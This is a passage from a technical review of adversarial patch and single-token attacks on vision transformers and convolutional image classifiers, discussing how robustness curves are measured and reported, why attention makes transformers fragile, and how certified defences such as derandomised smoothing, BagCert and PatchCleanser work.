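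The same check works between different kinds of budget. *CaptionFool* (2026) used both versions of Patch-Fool to make a model write captions chosen by the attacker. Rewriting seven whole tokens, or 1.2% of the image, worked reliably, but the sparse version needed 25 to 35% of the pixels for similar success. Any change to those seven tokens is also a change to 1.2% of the pixels, so an attacker who can choose pixels freely needs at most 1.2%, and 25 to 35% is not the smallest sparse budget that works. The sparse attack spread its changes out to look more natural, which may explain part of the difference.

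A researcher can repair a rising curve without running more attacks by counting an image that breaks at one budget as broken at every larger budget. The repaired curve can never rise, so checking for a rise is useful only on the results before the repair. A search that starts at one token and stops at the first success has this repair built in, so its curve will pass the check even if the attack is weak at every budget.

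An attacker who may rewrite all 196 tokens can replace the image with one from another class, so true robust accuracy at that budget is zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve until measured accuracy also reaches zero, because if it never does, something is wrong with the attack.

### Comparing models with different grids

One token is a different amount of picture in different models.

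| Input size | Token size | Tokens in the image | Pixels in one token | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 16 by 16 | 196 | 256 | 0.51% |
| 384 by 384 | 16 by 16 | 576 | 256 | 0.17% |
| 224 by 224 | 14 by 14 | 256 | 196 | 0.39% |
| 224 by 224 | 32 by 32 | 49 | 1,024 | 2.04% |

A researcher can let the attack change the same number of tokens, the same number of pixels or the same share of the image for every model. The share of tokens equals the share of the image, since the tokens cover the image without overlapping. The choice of budget can change which model ranks as more robust. If one model fails at an average of six tokens out of 576 and another at three out of 196, the first is more robust by token count, but the second is more robust by share of the image, since it fails at 1.5% and the first at 1.0%.

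The right comparison depends on the question. For attacks that stand in for a physical object, the natural choice is an equal share of the image, because a sticker fills the same share of a photograph at any resolution. We need an equal number of tokens to measure how much corrupting one input vector harms a transformer. An equal number of pixels is most useful for comparing token attacks with sparse attacks on images of the same size.

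In 2021 Joshi and colleagues compared models with an equal share of their tokens attacked, which meant attacking three tokens of ViT-384 for every one of ViT-224. ViT-384's accuracy was 90.03% with no attack and 1.33% with three tokens attacked, so its accuracy with one token attacked could be anywhere in between. We therefore can't tell from these results which model is more fragile when the same number of tokens is attacked.

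The later paper uses a larger attack square, 24 by 24 pixels, for ConvNeXt V2-Huge because that network takes a larger input. The square covers 0.51% of the image only if the input is 336 by 336 pixels; at 384 by 384, it covers 0.39%. The paper gives two accuracies for this network under a one-token attack, 73.28% and 61.76%, both labelled as using 16 by 16 squares. The lower figure may actually be for the 24 by 24 square, which would explain the difference.

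For the other models the square stayed at 16 by 16 pixels, even for DeiT3-Huge, whose tokens are 14 by 14. Every square on the attacker's grid touches exactly four of those tokens. DeiT3-Huge's accuracy of 21.87% "with one token" is therefore its accuracy when the attacker controls parts of four tokens. We can't compare it directly with DeiT3-Large's 55.27% as a one-token result.

Stating a budget in both pixels and percentages makes mistakes easier to catch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), for example, gives its ImageNet patch as 32 pixels wide, or 2% of the image. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, describe a 10 by 10 patch on a 224 by 224 image as barely 2%. The patch covers 0.2%, which a reader can work out because they also give the dimensions in pixels.

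### Reducing the curve to one number

The mean breaking budget is the area under the robust accuracy curve, so it is an obvious summary of the curve. Researchers also use this area to compare attacks on a fixed model. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks attacks over the whole curve, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that a smaller area means a stronger attack. A published area therefore depends on both the model and the attack.

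Very different curves can have the same area. Suppose a second classifier's ten images break at 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 tokens. Its mean is also 3.1, but its accuracy with two tokens attacked is 90%, compared with 40% for the first classifier. With four tokens attacked, its accuracy is 0%, compared with 30% for the first. The second classifier is the better choice if the concern is one small patch, and the first is better if the concern is larger patches.

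A few very robust images can also raise the mean substantially. If one of the images on which the first classifier failed at eight tokens had needed 50, the mean would have risen from 3.1 to 7.3 without changing accuracy at any budget below eight. In practice, the breaking budget of such an image is often not measured. If the search stops at 40 tokens, the researcher knows only that the image needs more than 40, and can't compute the mean without making an assumption about the images that survived.

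The median avoids both problems but can hide more of the difference between models. DeiT3-Large and ResNet101-D both have a median breaking budget of two tokens, because more than half of the images survive one token and fewer than half survive two. Their means differ. The table has no figures for three or four tokens, but accuracy at those budgets must lie between the figures for two and five, and similar limits apply to the other gaps. These limits put the mean measured breaking budget between 1.6 and 1.9 tokens for DeiT3-Large and at 2.5 or more for ResNet101-D.

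Scionis and colleagues propose a relative score. They imagine a model that is as robust on each image as the real model in their collection that does best on that image, then divide the area under each real model's curve by the area under the imaginary model's curve. This ranks models without requiring a choice of radius, but adding a new model to the collection can change every score. They acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large changes, and advise choosing between models by the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

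### What to publish with a curve

The patch placement rule can affect the shape of the curve as much as the model does. Kimhi and colleagues pasted a ready-made universal patch onto images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. At random positions, shrinking the patch from 50 by 50 to 25 by 25 pixels cut the fooling rate from 39% to 19%. When they counted an image as fooled if any tested position worked, the rate fell only from 84% to 79%. A reader who doesn't know the placement rule could misjudge how much patch size matters.

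A report of a robustness curve should therefore state:

- the exact model weights, the input size and the token size;
- the budget at each point as a number of tokens, a number of pixels and a share of the image, including any scaling between models;
- who chooses the position, and whether the attacker can choose again for each image;
- the attack used at each budget, with its steps and restarts, and whether successes at smaller budgets carry over to larger ones;
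- the number of test images, the clean accuracy (the point at K = 0) and the statistical uncertainty, for which Kimhi and colleagues use 95% intervals from resampling the images 1,000 times;
- the smallest breaking budget found for each image, with survivors marked as "more than" the largest budget tried;
- any certified accuracies at the same budgets, so that readers can see how far the true curve might lie below the measured one.

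The breaking budgets for individual images are the most useful data to release. Other researchers can use them to redraw the curve on a different scale, compute whichever average they prefer, and add a new attack's results by keeping the smaller budget for each image.

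## Why do transformers and convolutional networks respond differently to a few changed tokens?

A transformer usually copes better than a comparable convolutional network with random damage to an image, but an attacker can fool it more easily by rewriting one token. Gu and colleagues measured both effects on two pairs of ImageNet classifiers: DeiT-small (DeiT-S, 22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (25 million), and DeiT-tiny (5 million) with ResNet-18 (12 million). To imitate natural damage, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity to randomly chosen cells. The table gives fooling rates for corrupted and adversarial cells.

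| Cells changed | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 160 corrupted | 22.1% | 43.4% | 35.8% | 56.4% |
| All 196 corrupted | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |
| 1 adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 4 adversarial | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

DeiT-small made half as many new errors as ResNet-50 with 32 corrupted cells, but twice as many with one adversarial cell. One adversarial cell fooled DeiT-small more often than corrupting the whole image did, while corrupting the whole image fooled ResNet-50 more often. The gap between the models was wider when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, with one-token attacks succeeding on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50.

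### Why the training has to match

When trained with the same settings, DeiT-small reached a clean accuracy of 79.85% and ResNet-50 reached 78.79%. Two downloaded models, by contrast, may differ in their pretraining data, image augmentation and normalisation, any of which can affect robustness. For example, Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight standardisation, which rescales the weights in each layer, and one adversarial patch fooled it on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs, raised the rate to 71.1%, even though both networks were convolutional and had nearly the same clean accuracy (93.6% and 93.8%).

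Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) found an even larger effect in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* Under an attack with textured patches, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with standard training kept 19.7%. They then retrained the ResNet with two augmentation methods from the transformer's recipe: CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and RandAug, which applies random edits. CutMix alone raised the ResNet's accuracy under attack to 49.1%, and the two together raised it to 52.4%, so the transformer's 28-point lead had come from its training.

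The ResNet is still only slightly ahead in these results, whereas Gu and colleagues found it far ahead. The attacks probably explain the difference. Bai and colleagues' attack could cover up to 10% of the image, or about 20 tokens, but it built its patches from a fixed dictionary of textures, and DeiT-small still classified nearly half the images correctly. Gu and colleagues' attack could set every pixel in its patches freely, and it fooled DeiT-small on every image with four tokens, or 2% of the area. The texture attack was therefore a much weaker search, and its results are weaker evidence about the worst change possible within a budget.

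### How one token can dominate an attention layer

Gu and colleagues attribute the transformer's behaviour to attention. In simplified form, token $i$'s new vector is the sum of the previous layer's vectors, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$:

$$x_i^{l}=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j^{l-1}$$

Suppose an attacker changes token $k$'s vector from $x_k$ to $x'_k$, which also changes the weights from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$. Token $i$'s new vector then changes by

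$$\alpha'_{ik}\,(x'_k-x_k)+\sum_j(\alpha'_{ij}-\alpha_{ij})\,x_j$$

The first term is the change in token $k$'s content, multiplied by the weight the token now receives. The second is the effect of redistributing weight among the original vectors. If attention is spread evenly over 197 tokens, 0.5% of the change in token $k$ reaches token $i$ through the first term. If token $k$ receives 90% of the weight, 90% of its change reaches token $i$, and the other 196 tokens share the remaining 10% of the weight.

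A convolutional filter has no second term because its weights are fixed after training, so an attacker can change what a cell contains but can't make the filter give that cell more weight. Real transformers are a little more robust than the formula suggests because each layer adds its result to each token's old vector, so the attacked token never completely replaces that vector.

Attention could also explain why transformers resist natural damage such as blur or noise. A damaged cell may match few of the other tokens' queries and so receive little weight. In Gu and colleagues' attention maps, DeiT gave less weight to corrupted cells on the main object, while ResNet's feature maps were similar to those for clean images.

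The evidence that adversarial tokens attract attention is less direct. Gu and colleagues measured how much of the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to the pixels fell inside the attacked cell. The cell held 1.98% of the total gradient on DeiT-small, about four times its share of the image, and 0.42% on ResNet-50. The largest gradient fell inside the cell in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet-50. The networks clearly differ, but these results are far from enough to show that the attacked token takes nearly all the attention weight, as Gu and colleagues assume in their derivation.

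Fu and colleagues compared attention maps before and after an attack. The maps changed little under a 20-step PGD attack and much more under Patch-Fool. Patch-Fool's loss explicitly rewards attention to the attacked token, so we would expect the larger change even if the attack could succeed without it. Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks treat attention weights as nearly constant. Gu and colleagues used such an attack, so redirected attention may account for less of their 61.5% than they suggest.

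### Weakening attention, removing it and confining it

A more direct test is to make it harder for one token to dominate. Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores $Z_{ij}$ by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k\exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

A score lead of 10 gives a token 99% of the attention weight at the normal temperature of 1, 43% at a temperature of 2, and 6% at a temperature of 4. Smoothing attention made DeiT harder to fool and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. This is the best evidence for the attention account, because the experiment changed how the network distributes attention without changing its trained parameters. But an attacker could compensate with a bigger lead, since a lead of 20 restores the 99% weight at a temperature of 2. The attack used here maximised only cross-entropy, so a loss that directly raises the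 attention scores, like Attention-Fool's, would be a harder test.

*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, reports a related pattern. The paper sorts brain scans into five groups by how widely the tokens in a transformer's last layer spread their attention. The network was less vulnerable on scans where attention was spread more widely. Those scans may have differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment.

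MLP-Mixer has the same kind of token grid as a vision transformer, but instead of attention, it combines tokens using weights that stay the same for every image. In tests by Gu and colleagues, one adversarial token fooled a version of MLP-Mixer on 31.36% of images, close to ResNet-50's rate, so cutting an image into tokens isn't enough to cause the transformer's weakness. In 2021, Joshi and colleagues also found MLP-Mixer more robust than two vision transformers. With one token under attack, it kept 26.91% accuracy, compared with 17.27% for DeiT and 13.62% for ViT-224.

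In another test, however, Joshi and colleagues let the attacker change five tokens but limited the change in each value to 1/255. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, kept 5.98% accuracy, about the same as DeiT (6.31%) and less than ViT-224 (15.28%), while ResNet-50 kept 31.22%. Attention therefore can't be the whole explanation for the transformers' fragility, at least for small changes.

Swin is a transformer, but it resists token attacks about as well as a convolutional network. It confines attention to windows, which shift between layers so that tokens near a border can attend to new neighbours. Gu and colleagues suggest that confining attention this way stops one token from manipulating attention across the whole image. Smoothing barely changed Swin's fooling rate, which is consistent with their explanation. LeViT, which combines convolutional layers with attention, fell between the transformers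 and the convolutional networks in robustness, and smoothing did lower its fooling rate.

Joshi and colleagues trained four versions of Swin with different window shifts and attacked them with 16 by 16 squares.

| Window shift | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.04% | 33.52% |
| 1 | 82.01% | 36.18% |
| 2 | 82.02% | 42.49% |
| 3 | 81.94% | 38.07% |

Shifting the windows improved robustness, but more shifting was not always better. In Swin, the shift moves the borders of the windows and doesn't make tokens overlap, although Joshi and colleagues describe it as an overlap between neighbouring tokens and conclude that overlap makes a transformer more robust. The shift gives the attacked token's neighbours access to intact tokens from other windows, but it also lets the attacked token affect tokens in other windows, so it was not certain to help.

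Most of Swin's advantage seems to come from something other than the shift. The attack in this experiment probably covered five squares, as in the paper's other tests of square size. At that budget, ViT-224 kept 10.46% accuracy and ResNet101-D kept 19.28%, both well below the 33.52% for Swin with no shift. Confining attention to windows may account for much of the difference, but Swin also starts with smaller tokens, 4 by 4 pixels, and averages its final tokens instead of relying on a class token. The shift experiment can't separate these effects.

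### Alignment with the token grid

The 61.5% fooling rate for DeiT-small comes from patches that exactly cover one token. When Gu and colleagues placed the 16 by 16 patch at random, so that it usually covered parts of several tokens, the rate fell to 47.9%. DeiT-small was still more vulnerable than ResNet-50. Alignment therefore explains about 14 points of the 31-point gap between the two networks.

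Moving an optimised patch has a much larger effect. Gu and colleagues optimised patches for one position, then shifted them without re-optimising them. The table gives fooling rates after a shift in one direction.

| Shift | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.27% | 0.06% | 2.54% | 0.22% |
| 16 pixels (one token) | 8.43% | 0.31% | 29.15% | 0.46% |
| 32 pixels (two tokens) | 4.26% | 0.48% | 18.19% | 0.56% |

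The pattern arises because a transformer multiplies the values in every token by the same matrix. After a shift of 16 pixels, a different token contains exactly the same 768 values, so the resulting vector is the same and only the position vector differs. After a shift of one pixel, almost every value is multiplied by a different weight, and one column of the patch falls in the next token. Gu and colleagues' description of the patch as highly effective after a whole-token shift is generous for DeiT-small, where the attack succeeds 8.43% of the time, about 30 times the rate after a one-pixel shift but far below the 61.5% for patches in their original positions.

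A larger patch behaves similarly. With a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image, DeiT-small's fooling rate was 5.25% after a shift of 4 pixels and 34.5% after a shift of 16 pixels. ResNet-50's rate was about 6% in both cases.

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats this sensitivity as a serious obstacle to practical attacks, because an attacker often can't control exactly where a patch will fall on the grid. The obstacle applies to patches optimised for a single position. An attacker who knows the position can optimise for it, and the 47.9% rate shows that this works even when the patch is misaligned with the grid.

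### Position in the image

Patches fooled DeiT at similar rates wherever Gu and colleagues placed them, but they fooled the ResNets most often near the centre. ImageNet photographs usually have their main object in the centre, which could have caused this pattern. To check, Gu and colleagues selected images with the object in a corner, and patches in the centre still fooled the ResNet most often. When they selected images with the object exactly in the centre, DeiT's rates stayed about equal across positions.

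Researchers have suggested that central pixels affect more of a convolutional network's units than corner pixels do. A 3 by 3 filter that slides one pixel at a time covers a central pixel in nine positions but a corner pixel in at most four, and the difference builds up over many layers. In a transformer, every token can interact with every other token from the first layer, whatever its position.

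Lovisotto and colleagues found the same contrast with a stronger attack. Moving the patch from the top left corner to the centre reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B went from 0.1% to 0.2% and DeiT-B from 13.1% to 11.7%. A test with the patch fixed in a corner therefore overstates the convolutional network's robustness, although here ResNet-50 was still more accurate than both transformers with the patch in the centre.

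### Squares smaller than a token

In 2021 Joshi and colleagues found that transformers did at least as well as ResNets when the attacker's squares were smaller than a token. They concluded that transformers can compensate for changes to part of a token. The table gives accuracy for squares of different widths in their later experiment, where the attacker could change five squares.

| Width of each square | ViT-224 | DeiT3-Large | ResNet101-D | ResNet50 |
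|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 82.42% | 82.49% | 79.17% | 74.54% |
| 4 pixels | 68.23% | 68.56% | 63.44% | 46.88% |
| 8 pixels | 51.07% | 26.84% | 44.65% | 22.89% |
| 16 pixels | 10.46% | 0.33% | 19.28% | 4.65% |

ViT-224 is 6 points more accurate than ResNet101-D under attack with 8-pixel squares, but 9 points less accurate with 16-pixel squares. Doubling the width also quadruples the number of pixels the attacker controls, so the drop doesn't show that controlling a whole token matters in itself. Five 8-pixel squares contain 320 pixels, compared with 256 in one full token. ViT-224's accuracy was 51.07% with the five squares attacked and 59.46% with one full token attacked, while ResNet101-D's was 44.65% and 54.53%. At a similar number of pixels, attacking parts of five tokens did at least as much damage as attacking one whole token, and the difference was similar in both networks.

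When Lovisotto and colleagues shrank a single adversarial patch in the corner of the image to 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of a token, it reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 50.1%. A patch of 12 by 12 pixels reduced it to 6.3%, so any compensation within a token is limited.

### CLIP with one token under attack

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify photographs without training on the list of labels, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares each image with a short text for each label and picks the closest match. Joshi and colleagues found that changing one token made CLIP misclassify almost every image. They emphasise the versions of CLIP that process images with a transformer, but the convolutional versions did nearly as badly.

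| Image network | Clean accuracy | One token attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 66.83% | 1.48% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 73.54% | 3.61% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 58.36% | 6.55% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 61.18% | 7.24% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 80.16% | 37.10% |

An ordinary ResNet50 kept 38.33% in the same experiment, almost six times as much as CLIP's ResNet-50, and the type of network can't explain that difference. Fine-tuning, which trains CLIP further on labelled images, raised CLIP to about the level of the ordinary ResNet50. CLIP's weakness therefore seems to come mainly from its training or from the zero-shot method, with the transformer adding a few points.

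### How much of the ranking comes from the attack?

A strong attack that can choose its position leaves almost no accuracy gap between transformers and convolutional networks. Croce and Hein briefly optimised a 16 by 16 patch at each of 365 aligned and centred positions, then continued for 480 more steps at the most promising fifth. On 1,000 images, DeiT-S kept 0.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 1.2%. Patch-Fool, which also chose its position but used less computation per image, had left them at 6.25% and 24.00%. XCiT-S, a transformer that includes convolutions, kept 4.1%, the highest accuracy in Croce and Hein's comparison.

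The same attack weakens the case for alignment, because aligned and unaligned patches both reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to zero, although aligned ones raised its loss much more. The attack also reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 0% with the patch fixed in the corner, where Attention-Fool had left it at 13.1%.

These results are compatible with the gap Gu and colleagues measured. Their fooling rates appear to be averages over positions, and a ResNet that resists an attack in most places may still have one weak spot near the centre. At a typical position, the transformer is easier to fool and takes fewer steps. Successful attacks needed an average of 294 steps on DeiT-small compared with 455 on ResNet-50, and 65 on DeiT-tiny compared with 342 on ResNet-18. An attacker with enough computing time and a free choice of position can defeat either network on nearly every image, so their robust accuracy against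 a freely placed token differs little.

An attack can also reverse the ranking by using patches designed for other networks. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted patches onto 5,000 images, using ones that earlier researchers had optimised against three convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). ViT-B/16 kept 82.68% accuracy and Swin-Tiny 83.71%, each within about 2 points of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 fell from 82.70% to 60.85%. Kumar and Agarwal attribute the difference to architecture. The choice of patches is at least as likely a cause, because Gu and colleagues found that a one-token patch made for one network almost never fooled another.

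### How much comes from training?

Networks with the same architecture can differ as much as a transformer and a ResNet do. Lovisotto and colleagues' cross-entropy attack reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%, while DeiT-B, which has the same layout but was trained differently, kept 16.8%. Adversarial training can also change which kind of network is more robust. After training against small changes to every pixel, DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy in Croce and Hein's patch test and ResNet-50 kept 14.5%. ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, kept 21.9%, about the same as DeiT-S.

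Joshi and colleagues suggest that BEiT's pretraining particularly helps, because learning to fill in hidden parts of images might make the model less dependent on any one token. Their figures give this idea little support. With one token attacked, BEiT-Base kept 54.46% accuracy, compared with 59.46% for ViT-224, and with five tokens attacked both had about 10%. The models' training also differs in other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of filling in hidden parts.

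### DINOv2 and DINOv3

Many current systems build on transformers trained on unlabeled images, such as Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3. In 2026 tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, an undefended DINOv2 kept 7.2% accuracy under a 40 by 40 universal patch, compared with 3.6% for ViT-Base. Under LaVAN patches of the same size, DINOv2 kept 13.0% and ViT-Base 7.4%. The paper's tables contain errors elsewhere, so differences of a few points mean little, but there is no sign that the newer training made the transformer robust.

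In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four transformers with the ViT-B/16 layout to decide whether an image showed a person. They optimised a patch for each one and counted how often the network then missed the person.

| Pretrained model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DINO (the original version) | 99.97% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
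| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 40.04% |

The two ViTs differ by 26 points, and Cools and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger pretraining dataset, ImageNet-21k. That is plausible, but the patches were also trained for different numbers of steps. The DINOv3 figure is harder to interpret because the paper reports the network's accuracy without a patch as both 81.0% and 94.2%, and because the success rate includes people the network would have missed without the patch.

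The patches in this experiment covered 30 to 60% of the image, an area of at least 58 tokens. Neither experiment included a convolutional classifier, so the results don't show whether DINOv2 or DINOv3 is less robust than a matched convolutional network when an attacker can change only one token.

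## What can be proved about every attack within a budget?

A patch changes one region of an image, so it cannot affect a prediction computed only from the rest of the image. A norm-ball attack leaves no such region, because it can change every pixel. Certified defences against patches use this fact in different ways, but each provides a test for clean, labelled images. If an image passes, no patch within the budget can make the defended classifier mislabel it, whatever method the attacker uses. The share of images that pass is the certified accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy.

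### Interval bounds

The first certified defence against patches, which Chiang and colleagues published in 2020, tracks the range of values each unit in the network could take. For a given patch position, every value inside the patch starts with the range 0 to 1, and every value outside it starts at its exact value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies inside the patch and b = 0.4 lies outside. Its output must be between −1.2 and 0.8. In general, if a layer's inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have

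$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where W holds the layer's weights, b its constants, and |W| the weights without their signs. The method passes the ranges through every layer. It then checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image, it repeats this for all 784 positions.

These ranges always contain the true values but are often much too wide, because the method ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both equal a, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks on the worst-case scores, which encourages weights that keep the ranges narrow. Training on every position would have taken almost 15 days for their largest network, so they trained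 it on a sample of positions and checked every position afterwards. On CIFAR-10 it reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch. They thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet, where a 32 by 32 patch has 37,249 positions.

### Counting the votes a patch can reach

Levine and Feizi introduced derandomised smoothing in 2020. The method shows the classifier one narrow column of the image at a time, with everything else blank, counts each prediction as a vote, and returns the label with the most votes. It needs no bounds on what happens inside the network. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) used columns 19 pixels wide on 224 by 224 images. Columns wrap around at the edge, so they can start at any of the 224 horizontal positions, which gives 224 votes.

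A patch 32 pixels wide can affect only the columns that overlap it. Each column is 19 pixels wide, so the affected columns start anywhere from 18 pixels left of the patch's first pixel to its last pixel, for a total of 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. At worst, the attacker moves all 50 votes from the correct label to one rival, reducing the lead by 100. The prediction is therefore safe if the correct label leads by more than 100 votes. If only two labels receive votes, a lead of 163 to 61 is safe because the attacker can only reduce it to 113 to 111. At 162 to 62, the attacker could force a tie.

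Salman and colleagues found that transformers work better than ResNets as the voting classifier because they classify mostly blank images well. Against a 32 by 32 patch on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 18.3% with ResNet-50 and 38.3% with ViT-B. Transformers are also faster, since they can skip blank tokens. A 19-pixel column touches at most 3 of the 14 columns of tokens, so the network processes at most 42 of the 196 tokens for each vote. Widening the columns to 37 pixels raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% and barely changed its certified accuracy, which was 38.2%. The patch could then affect 68 votes instead of 50, but each vote was presumably more reliable.

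Column voting is weak against wide, short patches because its guarantee depends only on the patch's width. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 24-pixel patches of different shapes. Certified accuracy fell almost to zero for patches 12 pixels wide and 2 high, or 24 wide and 1 high. With the usual 4-pixel columns, a patch 12 pixels wide can change 15 of the 32 votes, so the winning class must lead by more than 30, which requires a unanimous vote. A patch 24 pixels wide can change 27 votes, so the lead would have to exceed 54, which is impossible with 32 votes.

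Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, uses a convolutional network in which each output is a vote based on a small square region of the image, such as 7 by 7 pixels. One pass through the network produces all the votes. With 7 by 7 regions, a 5 by 5 patch can affect 11 × 11 = 121 of the 1,024 votes on a CIFAR-10 image. BagCert reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy against that patch, twice the certified accuracy of interval bounds, and certified 10,000 images in 43 seconds. It also certified at least 40% of the images against 24-pixel rectangular patches of any proportions.

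BagCert also uses a sharper test, which checks whether the correct label's lead among the votes the patch can't reach is larger than the number of votes it can reach. The rule that the overall lead must exceed twice the number of reachable votes assumes that the correct label holds all of those votes. Suppose the correct label leads by 5 overall and the patch can reach 3 votes. The rule requires a lead of more than 6, so the image fails. But if the correct label leads by 4 among the votes out of reach, it still wins by 1 after the attacker gives all 3 reachable votes to another label. Checking each patch position this way raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9% for a 32 by 32 patch.

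The network and its answers were the same in both tests, so the whole increase in certified accuracy came from the proof. Certified accuracy therefore can't rank two models by how well they resist attack unless each model's certified accuracy is close to its accuracy under the best known attacks.

### Why masking twice works

PatchCleanser, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, hides the patch instead of outvoting it. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method uses a set of masks that are large enough and close enough together for at least one to cover the whole patch wherever it lies. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, the default is 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, in six rows of six.

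1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If all the answers with two masks agree, return that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes step 2, return the majority answer from step 1.

To certify an image, the researcher checks that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may use the same mask twice, so the check also covers each mask on its own. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs.

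Suppose an image passes, and an attacker then adds a patch. Let M be a mask that covers the patch. With M in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask. The classifier therefore gives the correct answer with M alone, and with M and any other mask, whichever is applied first.

We can now check each way the method could return a label:

- In step 1, the answers include the correct one from M, so if they all agree, they agree on the correct label.
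- In step 2, the answers for any first mask include the correct one obtained by adding M. They can't all agree on a wrong label.
- In step 3, a wrong majority would mean that M's correct answer was in the minority. But M's answers all agree in step 2, so the method would already have returned the correct label.

The defended classifier is therefore correct whatever the patch contains. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's architecture, so PatchCleanser can use an ordinary, accurate network. With ViT-B/16, it had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet in 2021, within a percentage point of the undefended network, and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 32 by 32 patch, compared with the previous best of 26.0%. The main drawback is speed. PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks reduced this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

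### Certified accuracy at different patch sizes

Training on masked images can raise certified accuracy, because the classifier has to be right when two masks hide parts of the image. PatchCleanser trains its classifiers on images with two randomly placed squares blanked out. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes Greedy Cutout, which finds the mask that raises the loss most, keeps it, and then looks for the second mask that raises the loss most. A version that searches with large masks before small ones needs 26 predictions per training image instead of 666.

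This raised ViT-B/16's certified accuracy against a patch covering 3% of the image from 52.5% to 57.7% with 9 masks, and from 58.1% to 62.3% with 36 masks. The table compares three defences that use ViT-B/16 on ImageNet; the last two use 36 masks.

| Patch | Smoothed ViT (2021) | PatchCleanser (2021) | Greedy Cutout (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 43.8% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| 2% (32 by 32) | 38.3% | 62.1% | 63.1% |
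| 3% (39 by 39) | 34.3% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| 8% (64 by 64) | n/a | 46.1% | n/a |
| 25% (112 by 112) | n/a | 20.5% | n/a |

Greedy Cutout helps most against larger patches, but it lowers clean accuracy by about a percentage point. PatchCleanser's result for a 112 by 112 patch is surprisingly high, given that the masks must be 130 pixels wide and two of them in opposite corners hide 65% of the image. For a fifth of the images, the classifier was still correct under every pair of masks.

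These figures also apply to token attacks. A 16 by 16 token fits inside a square covering 1% of the image, so PatchCleanser keeps at least 66.4% accuracy when an attacker can rewrite any one token. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced an undefended ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1% with one token in the corner. Masks that each hid exactly one token might do better, because no pair would hide more than about 1% of the image. Certification would then take 19,306 predictions per image (196 with one token hidden and 19,110 with two).

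*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for the 32 by 32 patch, 75.5% certified accuracy, with only one round of masking. Its masks cover every possible patch position k times, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images differ and one label has exactly k votes, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The idea is that the classifier will predict correctly under all k masks that cover the patch.

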